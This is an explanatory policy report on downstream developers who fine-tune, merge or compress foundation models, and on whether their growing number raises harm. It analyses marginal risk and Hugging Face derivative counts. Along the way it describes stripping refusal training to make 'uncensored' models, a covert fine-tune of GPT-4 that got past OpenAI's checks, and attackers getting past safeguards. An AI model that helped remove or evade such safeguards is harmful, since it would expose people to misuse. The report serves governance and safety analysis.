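# Growth in the number of downstream AI developers and the expected rise in harms from modified models

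## Downstream developers and the forecast of rising harm

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, such as summarising documents, writing computer code or producing images. Few organisations can afford to build one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Changing a finished model costs far less, and many firms, researchers and hobbyists do it. Anyone who modifies a foundation model that someone else built is a downstream developer, and the organisation that built and released the original is the upstream developer.

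In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, forecast that harms from modified models would increase as the number of downstream developers grew. They conceded that verified cases of such harm were hard to find. The European Union's AI Act puts duties mainly on upstream developers, and a downstream developer can undo the safety work those duties require.

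### What a downstream developer changes

Most foundation models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is stored as a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights. In the first and most expensive stage of training, a developer runs vast amounts of text or images through the network for weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little whenever the model makes a mistake. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of open models, explains that the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of them and ordinary software to run them has the model. Before release, the upstream developer usually adds refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

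Suppose a company that sells record-keeping software to hospitals wants a model to turn doctors' notes into discharge summaries. A general model can handle much of the medicine, but it misreads the local abbreviations and gets the format wrong. The company collects several hundred notes, each paired with a doctor's summary, and continues the training on those pairs alone. For each pair, the training software adjusts the weights so that the doctor's version becomes a more likely output. This further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, to change what it does, is called fine-tuning. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 per cent of the original training, according to a study by Davidson and colleagues that Williams and colleagues cite.

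A common method of fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. For example, one layer's weights might form a square grid *W* of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. The adapter for that layer consists of two thin grids, *B* (4,096 by 8) and *A* (8 by 4,096), and the model runs with *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. Together *B* and *A* contain about 65,500 numbers, 0.4 per cent as many as *W*. The adapter file is small enough to share separately, and anyone with the same original model can attach it.

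A developer can merge two models that descend from the same original by combining their weights, which needs no training. The simplest method averages each pair of corresponding weights. The hospital supplier might merge its summariser with a version that someone else had tuned for French. Compression stores each weight less precisely. At 4 bits per weight instead of 16, a model with 8 billion weights shrinks from about 16 gigabytes to 4 and can run on a laptop. A repackaged copy is a version that someone has compressed or reformatted to run on ordinary hardware, usually with the aim of keeping its behaviour the same. A derivative is any published model made from another published model by fine-tuning, merging, compression or a similar step.

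Scaffolding is software built around a model that lets it use tools, work through a plan or check its own answers, without changing its weights. The supplier could write a program that fetches a patient's earlier notes, passes them to the model, compares every drug name in the draft with a list and asks for a new draft if one is missing. Williams and colleagues count scaffolding as a modification, and their examples include prompting, or changing the model's input text to steer its output. They exclude people who use a model as it is for a specific purpose. That boundary is hard to apply, since a shop that writes a page of standing instructions for its customer-service chatbot could fall on either side of it. Where the boundary is drawn also affects any count, because a page of instructions leaves no trace, unlike a derivative on a public website.

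### Open weights and paid services

One way for the supplier to fine-tune is to take an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and change, and train it on its own computers. The patients' notes never leave the building, and nobody outside needs to know what the supplier did. A hospital has good reasons to want this privacy, but it is also available to someone who wants to remove the model's refusal training. Doing so produces a safety-stripped model, which its makers often call "uncensored".

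An upstream developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it, and people can run their copies where nobody monitors the use, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. A company can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. The best open-weight models tend to trail the leading closed models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which also credits open weights with decentralising power and enabling safety research.

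The other way is a paid service, where the supplier uploads its examples and the company running the service trains the model and keeps the weights on its own servers. The company can inspect the data, test the model and refuse to train or deploy it. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes how this works on Azure, the firm's cloud platform. Before training, an automated check scans the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the job fails if it finds material above a set severity. After training, a second check holds simulated conversations with the new model. If harmful answers come up too often, the customer cannot deploy it. Customers cannot change the thresholds. OpenAI tests tuned models in 13 categories and blocks those that fail too many examples in any one of them.

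Such checks can miss harmful fine-tuning. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's paid service to covertly fine-tune GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions. OpenAI still keeps the weights in such cases and can switch the model off.

OpenAI, one of the main providers of this supervised route, is phasing it out. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of products it is retiring, shows that the company closed fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had not used it before. On 2 July it also excluded organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 no customer will be able to start a new fine-tuning job. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying models. Some of these customers will probably rely on prompts and scaffolding instead. Others may move to open-weight models,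 which they can modify without going through a provider.

### The forecast and its original evidence

The forecast is a single sentence. With the number of downstream developers growing, Williams and colleagues wrote, "we should expect to see more harms like these materialise". The harms were deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings of real people, used for non-consensual sexual imagery and disinformation. The wording is the same in the first version of the article, from March 2025, and the journal version, from August 2025. Neither version gives a quantity, date or probability for the forecast.

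Behind it stand two claims: that modification can make a model more dangerous, and that more and more people are modifying models.

The researchers based the first claim on a body of technical work. A downstream developer can remove or weaken a model's safety features, sometimes without meaning to, and can also make the model more capable. Davidson and colleagues compared various cheap improvements, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, with the extra training computation an upstream developer would have needed for the same gain. Most of the improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and many were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Greater capability is not in itself harmful. The hospital supplier wants it too, and a security firm may make a model better at finding software flaws in order to fix them, but an attacker needs the same skill.

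The evidence for growth consisted of two figures. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, reportedly hosted over 900,000 of them, many of which seemed to be modified versions of others. It now hosts far more. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which sells access to OpenAI's models and lets customers modify them, grew from more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. The researchers put the number of downstream developers only "in the thousands". They expected it to keep growing because the tools were getting easier to use, demand for custom models was rising and starting out required little capital.

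Neither figure is a count of downstream developers. The Hugging Face total includes original models and can include hundreds of uploads from one person, but it omits developers who keep their models private, as a hospital supplier might. The Azure figures are customer numbers from marketing posts. Microsoft's *ChatGPT is now available in Azure OpenAI Service*, from March 2023, refers to over 1,000 customers "applying" the models, including the office-supplies company ODP, which was building a chatbot for its human resources staff. *Azure OpenAI Service Announces New Models and Multimodal Advancements* (Beatman, 2023) reports more than 18,000 customers in mid-November, but not how many had fine-tuned a model.

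Most of the growth to 18,000 probably came before customers could fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the service's best-known chat model. Frame (2023), in *Fine Tuning*, announced that option for Azure only on 16 October, and advised customers to try prompting first. Azure did have older fine-tuning options, but a customer on Microsoft's support forum described them as outdated (김학준, 2023, *When will the latest GPT 3.5 turbo fine-tuning released by OpenAI*). The Azure figures are still decent evidence of growth in downstream developers on the broad definition, which includes scaffolding and prompts and so covers a firm that connects a model to its own records and programs. They are much weaker evidence of how many people change weights, which is the kind of modification that raises most of the worry about lost safeguards.

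OpenAI gave a more direct figure, stating that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its own service since August 2023. That is twenty or more models per organisation on average, so the number of models is a poor guide to the number of developers. There is little reason to doubt the direction of the trend, but the original evidence does not show its size or how much of it consists of changes that could plausibly matter for safety.

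The evidence of harm was much thinner, and Williams and colleagues wrote that verifiable examples of downstream developers causing concrete harm were "surprisingly scarce". Modified versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, had made more realistic deepfakes possible, they noted, and the press had reported on deepfakes used for sexual images and disinformation. They did not know whether modified models had produced the reported deepfakes, but considered it plausible in at least some instances. They also took upstream developers' disclaimers of liability for modifications as a sign that the industry was worried. These disclaimers show that companies' lawyers have considered the risk, but they are not evidence that anyone has been harmed.

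They suggested two reasons why verified cases are scarce. It is difficult to prove that a modification caused a given harm, and journalists tend to report the misuse without asking which model was behind it or whether anyone had altered it. Both reasons are plausible, and they mean that the small number of verified cases is weak evidence of how common the harm is, and that a real increase could go unrecorded. The researchers recommended that policymakers monitor harms and investigate whether modified models were responsible.

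Proving that a modification caused harm requires showing that the harm would not have happened, or would have been smaller, had the model been left as released. If a fraudster writes a convincing email with a model whose safeguards have been removed, but the original model would have written the same email on request, removing them made no difference. Marginal risk is a broader measure, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives existing technology without AI as one possible baseline. Against that baseline, a fraudster who already has good email templates may gain little from any model, modified or not.

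### Three readings of the forecast

"More harms" can mean at least three things, and they can come apart:

- **Total harm:** modified models cause more harm this year than last.
- **Harm per use:** a given use of a modified model is more likely to cause harm, or causes worse harm, than before.
- **Share of all AI harm:** modified models account for a larger part of the harm that AI causes.

Harm from modified models can rise in total even as the harm per use and the share of all AI harm fall. In an invented example, people use modified models 100 million times in one year, and 100 serious harms result, out of 1,000 from AI of every kind. Two years later there are 300 million uses and 150 harms, out of 3,000. Harms from modified models have risen by half, but the rate has halved from one per million uses to one per two million, and the share has dropped from 10 per cent to 5. The forecast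 would be correct if it referred to the number of harms, but not if it meant that modification had become more dangerous. If upstream developers made their own services much safer, the share due to modified models could also rise while the number of harms from them fell.

Each reading also needs different data. The total requires a count of harms that investigators have traced to a modification. Harm per use also requires a measure of how much people use modified models. The number of models on a website doesn't measure this, since many uploads may have no users. The share requires identifying which model caused each harm across all of AI, including the many cases nobody has investigated.

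Williams and colleagues' wording best fits a rise in total harm. They tied the rise to the number of developers and did not claim that the average modification was becoming more harmful. Their condition for stricter rules also concerned the amount of harm. The case for regulating downstream developers directly would grow stronger, they wrote, if "sufficient harms" arose from modified models despite voluntary guidance and duties on upstream developers.

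## Reasons why more modifiers may or may not mean more harm

More downstream developers will not necessarily cause more harm. In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, published more than a year before the forecast, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) explained in detail how one could lead to the other. They treated risk as the product of hazard (how severe and common the sources of harm are), exposure (how much people come into contact with them) and vulnerability (how badly people suffer when they do), but their argument covers only hazard. Even if cheaper fine-tuning increases hazard, as they claim, better defences could keep the resulting harm from rising.

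### Cheaper fine-tuning and shared costs

Fine-tuning has become cheaper partly because of adapters. Chan and colleagues cite research in which combining adapters with compression reduced the memory needed 15-fold. They also expected models to write more of the training examples, though evidence on how well this worked was mixed in 2023.

A thought experiment illustrates how cheaper fine-tuning could lead to more attacks. Each small group that would like to carry out a chemical attack weighs what it would gain against the money, effort and danger involved, and attacks if the gain is greater. Cheaper fine-tuning doesn't change what any group wants, but a model tuned to coach the group makes an attack less demanding. Some groups that would otherwise have given up would then go ahead, though most may still do nothing.

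Defenders can fine-tune models too, and their gains might cancel the attackers'. Chan and colleagues think this is unlikely. A state deters attackers by identifying and punishing them. When a state can't do this, they argue, it is usually because it lacks sensors in the right places or its police cannot cross a border, and a fine-tuned model helps with neither. This argument is less convincing for cybercrime, where much of a defender's work is searching code and records, which models do well.

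They also considered the objection that falling costs will soon let anyone train a capable model from scratch, so fine-tuning makes little difference. If GPT-4 cost $100 million to train and the cost halved every nine months, it would take about 12 years to reach $1,000. Society could use that time to prepare. However, the halving rate comes from computer vision, and if costs fell twice as fast, it would take about six years.

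The argument is weakest when something other than computing cost limits an attacker. Chan and colleagues acknowledged that some groups lack expertise or suitable training data, and that practical know-how may not be written down. They also conceded that the models of 2023 did not seem useful for chemical attacks and that the hazards had "not yet materialized".

Modifying a model now requires less expertise. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tested whether AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could fine-tune small models in ten hours on one high-end chip. The best agent's models averaged 23.2 per cent across tests of mathematics, coding and other skills, compared with 51.1 per cent for the upstream developers' own tuned versions. On one test of how well models use software tools, an agent's model beat the official version. Agents have improved since then, so people who cannot write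 training code can increasingly have an agent do it, though data on dangerous subjects may still be hard to find.

The other trend is cost sharing, in which many people each contribute a little computing power over the internet, or fine-tune separate models and merge them. Large-scale training of this kind was mostly a prospect when Chan and colleagues wrote, but *INTELLECT-2* (2025) described training a model with 32 billion weights on a global network of computers that anyone could join.

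Sharing costs makes oversight harder. Testing a model for dangerous abilities can require specialists from several fields over a long period, and it is hard to make a loose group of contributors, some of them anonymous, pay for that. An outside body could do the testing but might not keep up with the number of models. The paper's conference abstract also warns of "diffusing responsibility for harms", though the full paper develops the point about oversight and leaves legal liability to future work. For example, if the hospital supplier merges its summariser with a stranger's French version and the result misstates a dose, each may have tested their own model properly without anyone testing the combination.

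### What each developer does not know

Well-meaning developers can also cause harm because knowledge of the model is split between them and the upstream developer. Williams and colleagues call this "distributed responsibility". A downstream developer may know little about how the original model was trained, so may not notice that a change has weakened a safeguard. A customer of a paid service may notice but have too little access to fix it. The upstream developer knows the model better but cannot foresee every change that thousands of others will make.

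Suppose the upstream developer taught the model to be careful with questions about overdoses. The hospital supplier then trains the model on several hundred notes full of drug doses, which makes it less careful. The supplier doesn't know about the safeguard, so it tests only the summaries. Even if the upstream developer finds the weakness and releases a better version, patients benefit only if the supplier adopts it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes this limitation for open-weight models in general.

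### A simple model of added harm

These arguments concern different quantities, which a simple formula can separate. For each modified model *i*, let *u* be the number of times people use it in a year, *h* the average harm per use, and *f* the fraction of that harm that other tools would not have produced. The total added harm *H* is the sum over all modified models:

*H* = Σ *u*ᵢ × *h*ᵢ × *f*ᵢ

"Other tools" here means original models as released, paid services, search engines and ordinary software, but not other modified models. If it included them, the sum could miss real harm. For example, if 100 identical safety-stripped models helped fraudsters in a way nothing else did, deleting any one of them would change nothing, because its users would switch to the other 99. Each model's *f* would then be zero, and so would the sum, even though deleting all 100 would prevent the fraud.

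In an invented example, a popular model has 1 million uses a year and causes an average of $0.02 of harm per use. Other tools would have produced 95 per cent of that harm (*f* = 0.05), so the model adds $1,000. A specialised model has only 2,000 uses a year but causes $5 of harm per use, and other tools would have produced 20 per cent of it (*f* = 0.8), so it adds $8,000. A thousand more models that nobody uses would add no harm. The number of downstream developers therefore affects harm only through the models they make and how people use them, and a count of developers could be misleading if most downloads go to a few models.

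In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used a similar calculation for cyberattacks that use any kind of AI. They multiplied the number of attackers, the attacks each attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage from each success. The product of the first two factors corresponds roughly to *u*, and the product of the last two to *h*. To find what AI adds, they first estimated the harm with little or no AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the method, explains that this baseline comes from historical rates, case studies, incident reports and expert review.

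Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI systems of the time increased total harm in seven of nine scenarios, with no single factor responsible for most of the increase. They advised against basing decisions on the exact figures. The nine cybersecurity experts who gave estimates for one scenario disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. An estimate of *H* for modified models would probably be least certain about the same quantities, especially since nobody can observe most uses of an open-weight model.

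Modification can increase harm in three ways, and experiments have demonstrated each one. They affect different factors in the formula, and the likely effects are listed below.

| Change to the model | Number of uses (*u*) | Average harm per use (*h*) | Fraction other tools would not have produced (*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone removes safeguards on purpose | Rises as people whom the original refused start using the derivative | Rises, because the model complies and more of its users intend harm | High if other models reliably refuse, low if rewording a request gets past them |
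| A developer weakens safeguards by accident | Changes little, since people use the model for its ordinary purpose | Rises slightly for a large number of ordinary users | Often high, since most of these users would not have looked for harmful output elsewhere |
| A developer makes the model more capable | Rises as the model becomes useful for more tasks | Rises for harmful tasks, but may fall for ordinary ones if the model makes fewer mistakes | High only if the model can now do something harmful that other tools cannot |

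Very few developers are needed to deliberately remove a model's safeguards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* distinguishes ordinary users, who do not change weights, from skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, who can. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then run without the team's skills. One developer may thus supply 100,000 users, and another 10,000 developers repeating the work would add almost no further harm. The largest open-weight models are partly an exception, since running and fine-tuning them takes expertise and a lot of computing power.

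Harm from accidentally weakened safeguards depends more directly on the number of developers than harm from deliberate removal does, since each well-meaning firm exposes its own customers to its mistakes. If accidents are the main source of harm, growth in ordinary commercial fine-tuning matters more than growth in the number of people publishing models with their safeguards removed.

### How rare events add up

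Even if each developer is very unlikely to cause severe harm, the chance that at least one of them will becomes large with enough developers. Suppose each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a severe harm, independently of the others. With *N* developers, the chance of at least one such harm in a year is 1 − 0.99999^*N*, which is about 10 per cent for 10,000 developers and about 63 per cent for 100,000. The average number of harms per year rises from 0.1 to 1, even though each developer's risk is unchanged.

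The calculation assumes that developers cause harm independently. In practice many of them start from the same few original models and inherit the same flaws. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) compares this with the Meltdown and Spectre attacks, which exposed a huge number of computers at once because so many used similar processors. It adds that customisation can make models behave less alike, which would reduce the problem.

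In an extreme case, 100,000 developers build on ten original models, 10,000 on each, and all the harm comes from flaws in the originals. Each original has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a flaw that causes harm through every derivative. The average is still one harm per year, as it would be if each developer independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing harm. But the chance of any harm in a given year falls from 63 per cent to about 0.01 per cent, and a single flaw causes 10,000 harms at once. The true degree of dependence is surely somewhere between these two cases. The more developers share, the less we can infer about the risk from a few years without harm.

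The other assumption, that every developer has the same chance of causing harm, matters more for the forecast. Suppose that among the first 10,000 developers, ten intend harm and each has a 1 in 100 chance per year of causing it, while the rest have no chance. The average is again 0.1 harms per year, and the chance of at least one is about 10 per cent. If the next 90,000 developers are all harmless hospital suppliers and hobbyists, that chance stays at 10 per cent instead of rising to 63 per cent. If cheaper tools raise the number of malicious developers from ten to 200, the chance rises to 87 per cent.

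Chan and colleagues' argument implies that lower costs bring in some malicious people whom the expense had deterred, but it doesn't show how many there are, or whether they make up a larger share of newcomers than of existing developers. Their share of newcomers could be smaller, since people determined to misuse a model may have learned to modify one early, leaving mostly businesses to join later. The chance that a given developer causes harm can also change over time, rising as the original models become more capable and falling as defences improve. Growth in numbers alone therefore supports the forecast only weakly, and evidence about who the new developers are would be more useful.

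### Whether other tools would do the same damage

The strongest reason to doubt the forecast concerns *f*. Kapoor and colleagues argue that a model's risk should mean its marginal risk, and they propose six steps for assessing it. An analyst first identifies the threat and who might carry it out, the existing risk without open-weight models, and the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, asks how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Their subject is open-weight models in general, but the same steps apply to modified ones.

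Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from open-weight models to be low in one of the two cases they examined, the automated discovery of software flaws. Attackers had long used automated tools to find flaws, and defenders used the same tools to find and repair them first. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating this with open-weight models, and they expected AI to help defenders too.

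Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without consent, where they considered the marginal risk substantial and pointed to real incidents. Photo-editing and face-swapping software already existed, but people could fine-tune an open-weight image model to depict a particular person, and once someone shared the tuned model, non-experts could use it easily. Such models run on phones and laptops, so preventing their use is hardly feasible, although websites can act against the tuned models and the resulting images. This is the clearest case for the forecast, since fine-tuning supplied the ability that older tools lacked.

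They also examined seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies could not show by themselves that open-weight models had increased risk, though this does not make them wrong.

The judgement on software flaws dates from February 2024 and should not be applied to current models. Almost two years later, Murray and colleagues estimated more harm from AI in most of their cyberattack scenarios. Z.AI, a Chinese upstream developer, cited the potential for misuse when it let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model before publishing the weights, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI co-wrote. The six steps remain useful, but an analyst has to repeat them as models and defences change. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the steps cannot cover threats nobody has thought of yet.

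### When people can switch tools

If a fraudster can replace a modified model with another tool without any disadvantage, *f* is zero for that use. AI companies have reasoned similarly about lowering their own safeguards when a competitor's equally capable model has weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines this reasoning and explains that misuse stays the same only if malicious users know about the riskier alternative, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together.

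They considered the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. A malicious user may know only the most famous model. Moving from a paid service to an open-weight model can require new hardware and skills. Two models with different strengths can do more harm together than either could alone. A modified model could therefore add harm even when something equally dangerous is already available. The conditions are easiest to meet for simple tasks such as writing a fraudulent email, which many tools do well.

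The substitution argument is much weaker for accidents. A person who receives bad medical advice from a carelessly tuned chatbot was not looking for bad advice. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues similarly argue that accidents are likely to increase with the number of people exposed, even if another risky model already exists.

The choice of baseline can also hide a rise in risk. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, contrast a baseline without modern AI with one that includes the riskiest models already available. If each new model adds 2 per cent to the risk from everything before it, every release looks minor against the second baseline, but the risk doubles after 35 releases. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers use inconsistent baselines, so risk could grow undetected across the industry.

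A small *f* can still matter if the total is large. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Likewise, modified models that add 1 per cent to a very common type of fraud may do more damage than those that double a rare one.

### Defence and stronger original models

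Some modifications prevent harm, such as those a security firm makes to find and fix software flaws. Defenders can run an adapted open-weight model on their own computers during an attack, without depending on an outside provider. Researchers also need to fine-tune models to study their weaknesses. Chan and colleagues accept that cheaper fine-tuning could lead to more attacks but less total damage, if it improves defences enough. The formula counts only added harm, so a full account would subtract the harm such work prevents, including harm from attacks that use no modified model.

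Better original models could also make modification less necessary. Someone who had to fine-tune an older model to get useful help with a cyberattack may be able to get that help from a newer one without fine-tuning, if they can get past its refusals. Sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*. For these attackers, changing the weights may not be worth the effort.

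But stronger models can also make removing safeguards more valuable. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. Upstream developers are also getting better at training models to resist attacks. If clever prompts stop working while fine-tuning still removes the safeguards, more misuse will move to modified models. The outcome depends on whether prompting or fine-tuning remains the easier way to get past refusals, and this could differ between skilled and unskilled attackers.

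### What each side should expect to see

Both sides can expect more modified models, and probably more misuse of AI in general, so neither trend would show which side is right. The sides differ on what investigators should find when they examine cases closely.

If more downstream developers lead to more harm, then harms traced to modified models should increase even after allowing for better reporting. Some of the people responsible should be newcomers who previously lacked the money or skill to modify a model, as Chan and colleagues' cost argument implies. The original model should often refuse requests that the modified one fulfilled, and the offender should have had no easy alternative. Harm should also fall, at least for a while, when websites remove widely used safety-stripped models. If accidents account for much of the increase, tests of ordinary commercial derivatives should reveal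 safeguards that developers weakened unknowingly.

If other tools can easily replace modified models, the number of developers could grow tenfold with little effect on harm. Investigators would mostly find established offenders who had switched tools or could have got the same help from an unmodified model. Removing one modified model would not reduce the damage, because its users would move to other tools. As original models improved, the share of misuse involving modified models would shrink. If defenders gained more than attackers, attempts might rise while losses fell.

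More modifiers may well increase some kinds of harm more than others. Kapoor and colleagues' analysis predicts a clear increase in sexual image abuse, where fine-tuning gave people an ability they had lacked, but a much smaller one in fraud that needs only a persuasive email. A total for all harms could rise because of sexual image abuse without showing whether fraud had increased.

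## Platform counts of modified models and their makers

Hugging Face now holds more than three times the 900,000 models that Williams and colleagues cited. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg analysed 1.86 million models on the platform in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (August 2025). The total was 2.43 million at the start of 2026 and 2.96 million by the end of July, according to Hugging Face's summer report, as cited by the technology analysis firm theCUBE Research. It was over 3 million by Hugging Face's fall report of 30 November, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Hugging Face's online catalogue, *Models*, showed 3,192,960 in late 2026.

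The total includes every public model that nobody has deleted, even if its maker lost interest years ago. It could keep rising even if fewer people modified models each year, so the number of models added per month is more informative. That number averaged about 76,000 in the first seven months of 2026. It seems to have been over 100,000 between August 2025 and the start of 2026, which would mean that growth has slowed. However, Laufer and colleagues may have collected their data before they published. If they collected it in June 2025, most of the difference disappears.

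Counts of derivatives leave out original models. The best-documented counts are for Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Hugging Face (2026) put Qwen's derivatives at more than 113,000 in its spring report. Its summer report, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, gave 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models. Alibaba's own figure for Qwen, which Fortune (2026) reported in the same month, was twice Hugging Face's summer figure.

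| Who counted | When published | Derivatives of Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, spring report | March 2026 | Over 113,000, or over 200,000 if every model tagged "Qwen" counts |
| Hugging Face, summer report | August 2026 | 151,448 |
| Alibaba | August 2026 | Over 300,000 |
| Hugging Face, fall report | November 2026 | Over 170,000 |

Hugging Face's own figures are consistent with each other. Its summer report put the growth in Qwen derivatives at 180 to 210 a day for the first seven months of 2026. Counting back from 151,448 at that rate gives between 107,000 and 113,000 at the start of the year, close to the spring figure. Alibaba may use a broader definition or include other websites. Either way, what is counted changes the total far more than several months of growth do.

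### How researchers reconstruct family trees

Laufer and colleagues used each model's metadata, a short structured record, to work out which models descend from which. The metadata includes the uploader's name, the upload date, the number of downloads and a set of tags. One kind of tag identifies the parent (the model the uploader started from) and the type of change, such as fine-tuning, an adapter, a merge or compression.

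The researchers requested these records from Hugging Face in batches of up to 1,000 until they had them all. When a tag named a parent, they drew an arrow from the parent to the derivative. Following the arrows backwards from any model leads to one with no named parent, and all its descendants form its family tree. A merge joins branches because it has more than one parent, and the researchers left merges out when they compared relatives.

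IBM's Granite 3.1, a language model, has 146 derivatives in the data. Only 18 come directly from IBM's model, of which five are fine-tuned versions and 13 are compressed ones. The other 128 descend from two of the five fine-tuned versions. An analyst who looked only for models listed as direct derivatives of IBM's original would miss these 128, nearly 90 per cent of the family. If one of those two fine-tuned versions lost a safeguard, dozens of later models could also lack it, even though their makers never touched it.

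The method depends on uploaders filling in the tags. If the hospital supplier published its summariser without naming the model it started from, the summariser would look like an original, and anything built on it would appear to belong to a separate family. Uploaders usually declare a parent in the model card, a document describing the model. Laufer and colleagues found that only 67 per cent of models had one, leaving about 613,000 without. Cards also tend to get shorter and contain more template text with each generation, so the record is probably worst for the models furthest from an upstream developer.

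Even a correct tag can mislead readers about whose model a derivative is based on. According to the summer report, the third-largest source of derivatives after Qwen and Google is Unsloth, an account that publishes compressed and ready-to-tune builds of other developers' models. Someone who fine-tunes Unsloth's build of a Qwen model may name Unsloth as the parent, and an analyst will then credit Unsloth with the derivative unless they trace it one step further back to Qwen.

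Laufer and colleagues found that licences also change along model family trees, drifting from restrictive towards permissive, at times contrary to the upstream developer's terms. An upstream developer that relies on its licence to forbid harmful uses may find that the licence of a derivative two generations later omits the restriction.

Better records are possible but expensive. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, paid trained annotators $25 an hour to establish the origins, training methods and other details of 2,875 popular models, because Hugging Face's metadata often lacked them. Model size was less expensive to fill in, because they could estimate it from file size, which raised coverage from 23.6 per cent of models to 98 per cent. File size cannot identify a model's parent, but Laufer and colleagues cite research on predicting family relationships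 from model weights, which could eventually fill some of the gaps without relying on uploaders.

### Which derivatives people download

Repackaged copies make up a large and fast-growing part of the total. Many of them use GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. The number of model repositories (pages that each hold one model's files) declaring GGUF software rose by 464 per cent in the first seven months of 2026, while the number of all model repositories rose by 21.5 per cent, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an account of the summer report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Upstream developers make few of these copies. Qwen had published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a digest of the same report. If Hugging Face counts these conversions as derivatives, they make up nearly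 a fifth of Qwen's 151,448 derivatives.

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, used a stricter definition. They tracked about 1,500 leading language models and counted a derivative only if it was tagged as based on one of them and had more than five downloads. They also excluded repackaged copies, which they wrote were especially common for small, popular models. Their count is therefore closer to the number of models whose behaviour someone meant to change.

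By this measure, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. The share based on models from Meta, the American company behind the Llama family, fell from a peak of 44 per cent in August 2024 to 11 per cent. Many downstream developers therefore rely on the same model family, and a flaw common to Qwen models could affect most new derivatives of leading language models at once. However, Alibaba counts more than 460 models in the family, and a flaw in one may not exist in the others.

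Lambert and Brand's figures show which models developers build on, but not whether anyone uses the resulting models. Longpre and colleagues came closer to measuring use with Hugging Face's download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. For some comparisons they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching old models that nobody is really using. For example, vLLM, a program for running models, downloads one small model from 2022 whenever its makers run their tests.

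Among models published between August 2024 and August 2025, the account with the most downloads belonged to the community around LM Studio, a program for running models on personal computers. It had 16.4 per cent of the total, followed by the Chinese upstream developer DeepSeek with 9.6 per cent, an account that repackages models for the image software ComfyUI with 5.4 per cent, and Qwen's official account with 4.6 per cent. Together, the LM Studio and ComfyUI accounts, which mostly repackage other people's work, had about 50 per cent more downloads than DeepSeek and Qwen, two of the most important upstream developers.

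Longpre and colleagues describe a new layer of intermediaries between upstream developers and users, who compress, repackage or fine-tune models, or build artistic adapters for them. According to Hugging Face's summary of the same research, independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17 per cent before 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025, while industry's share fell from around 70 per cent to 37 per cent. Some independent developers train original models, so these shares do not measure derivatives exactly. They are still better evidence for the forecast than a count of repositories, because they show that people outside the large companies supply a growing share of the models that others download.

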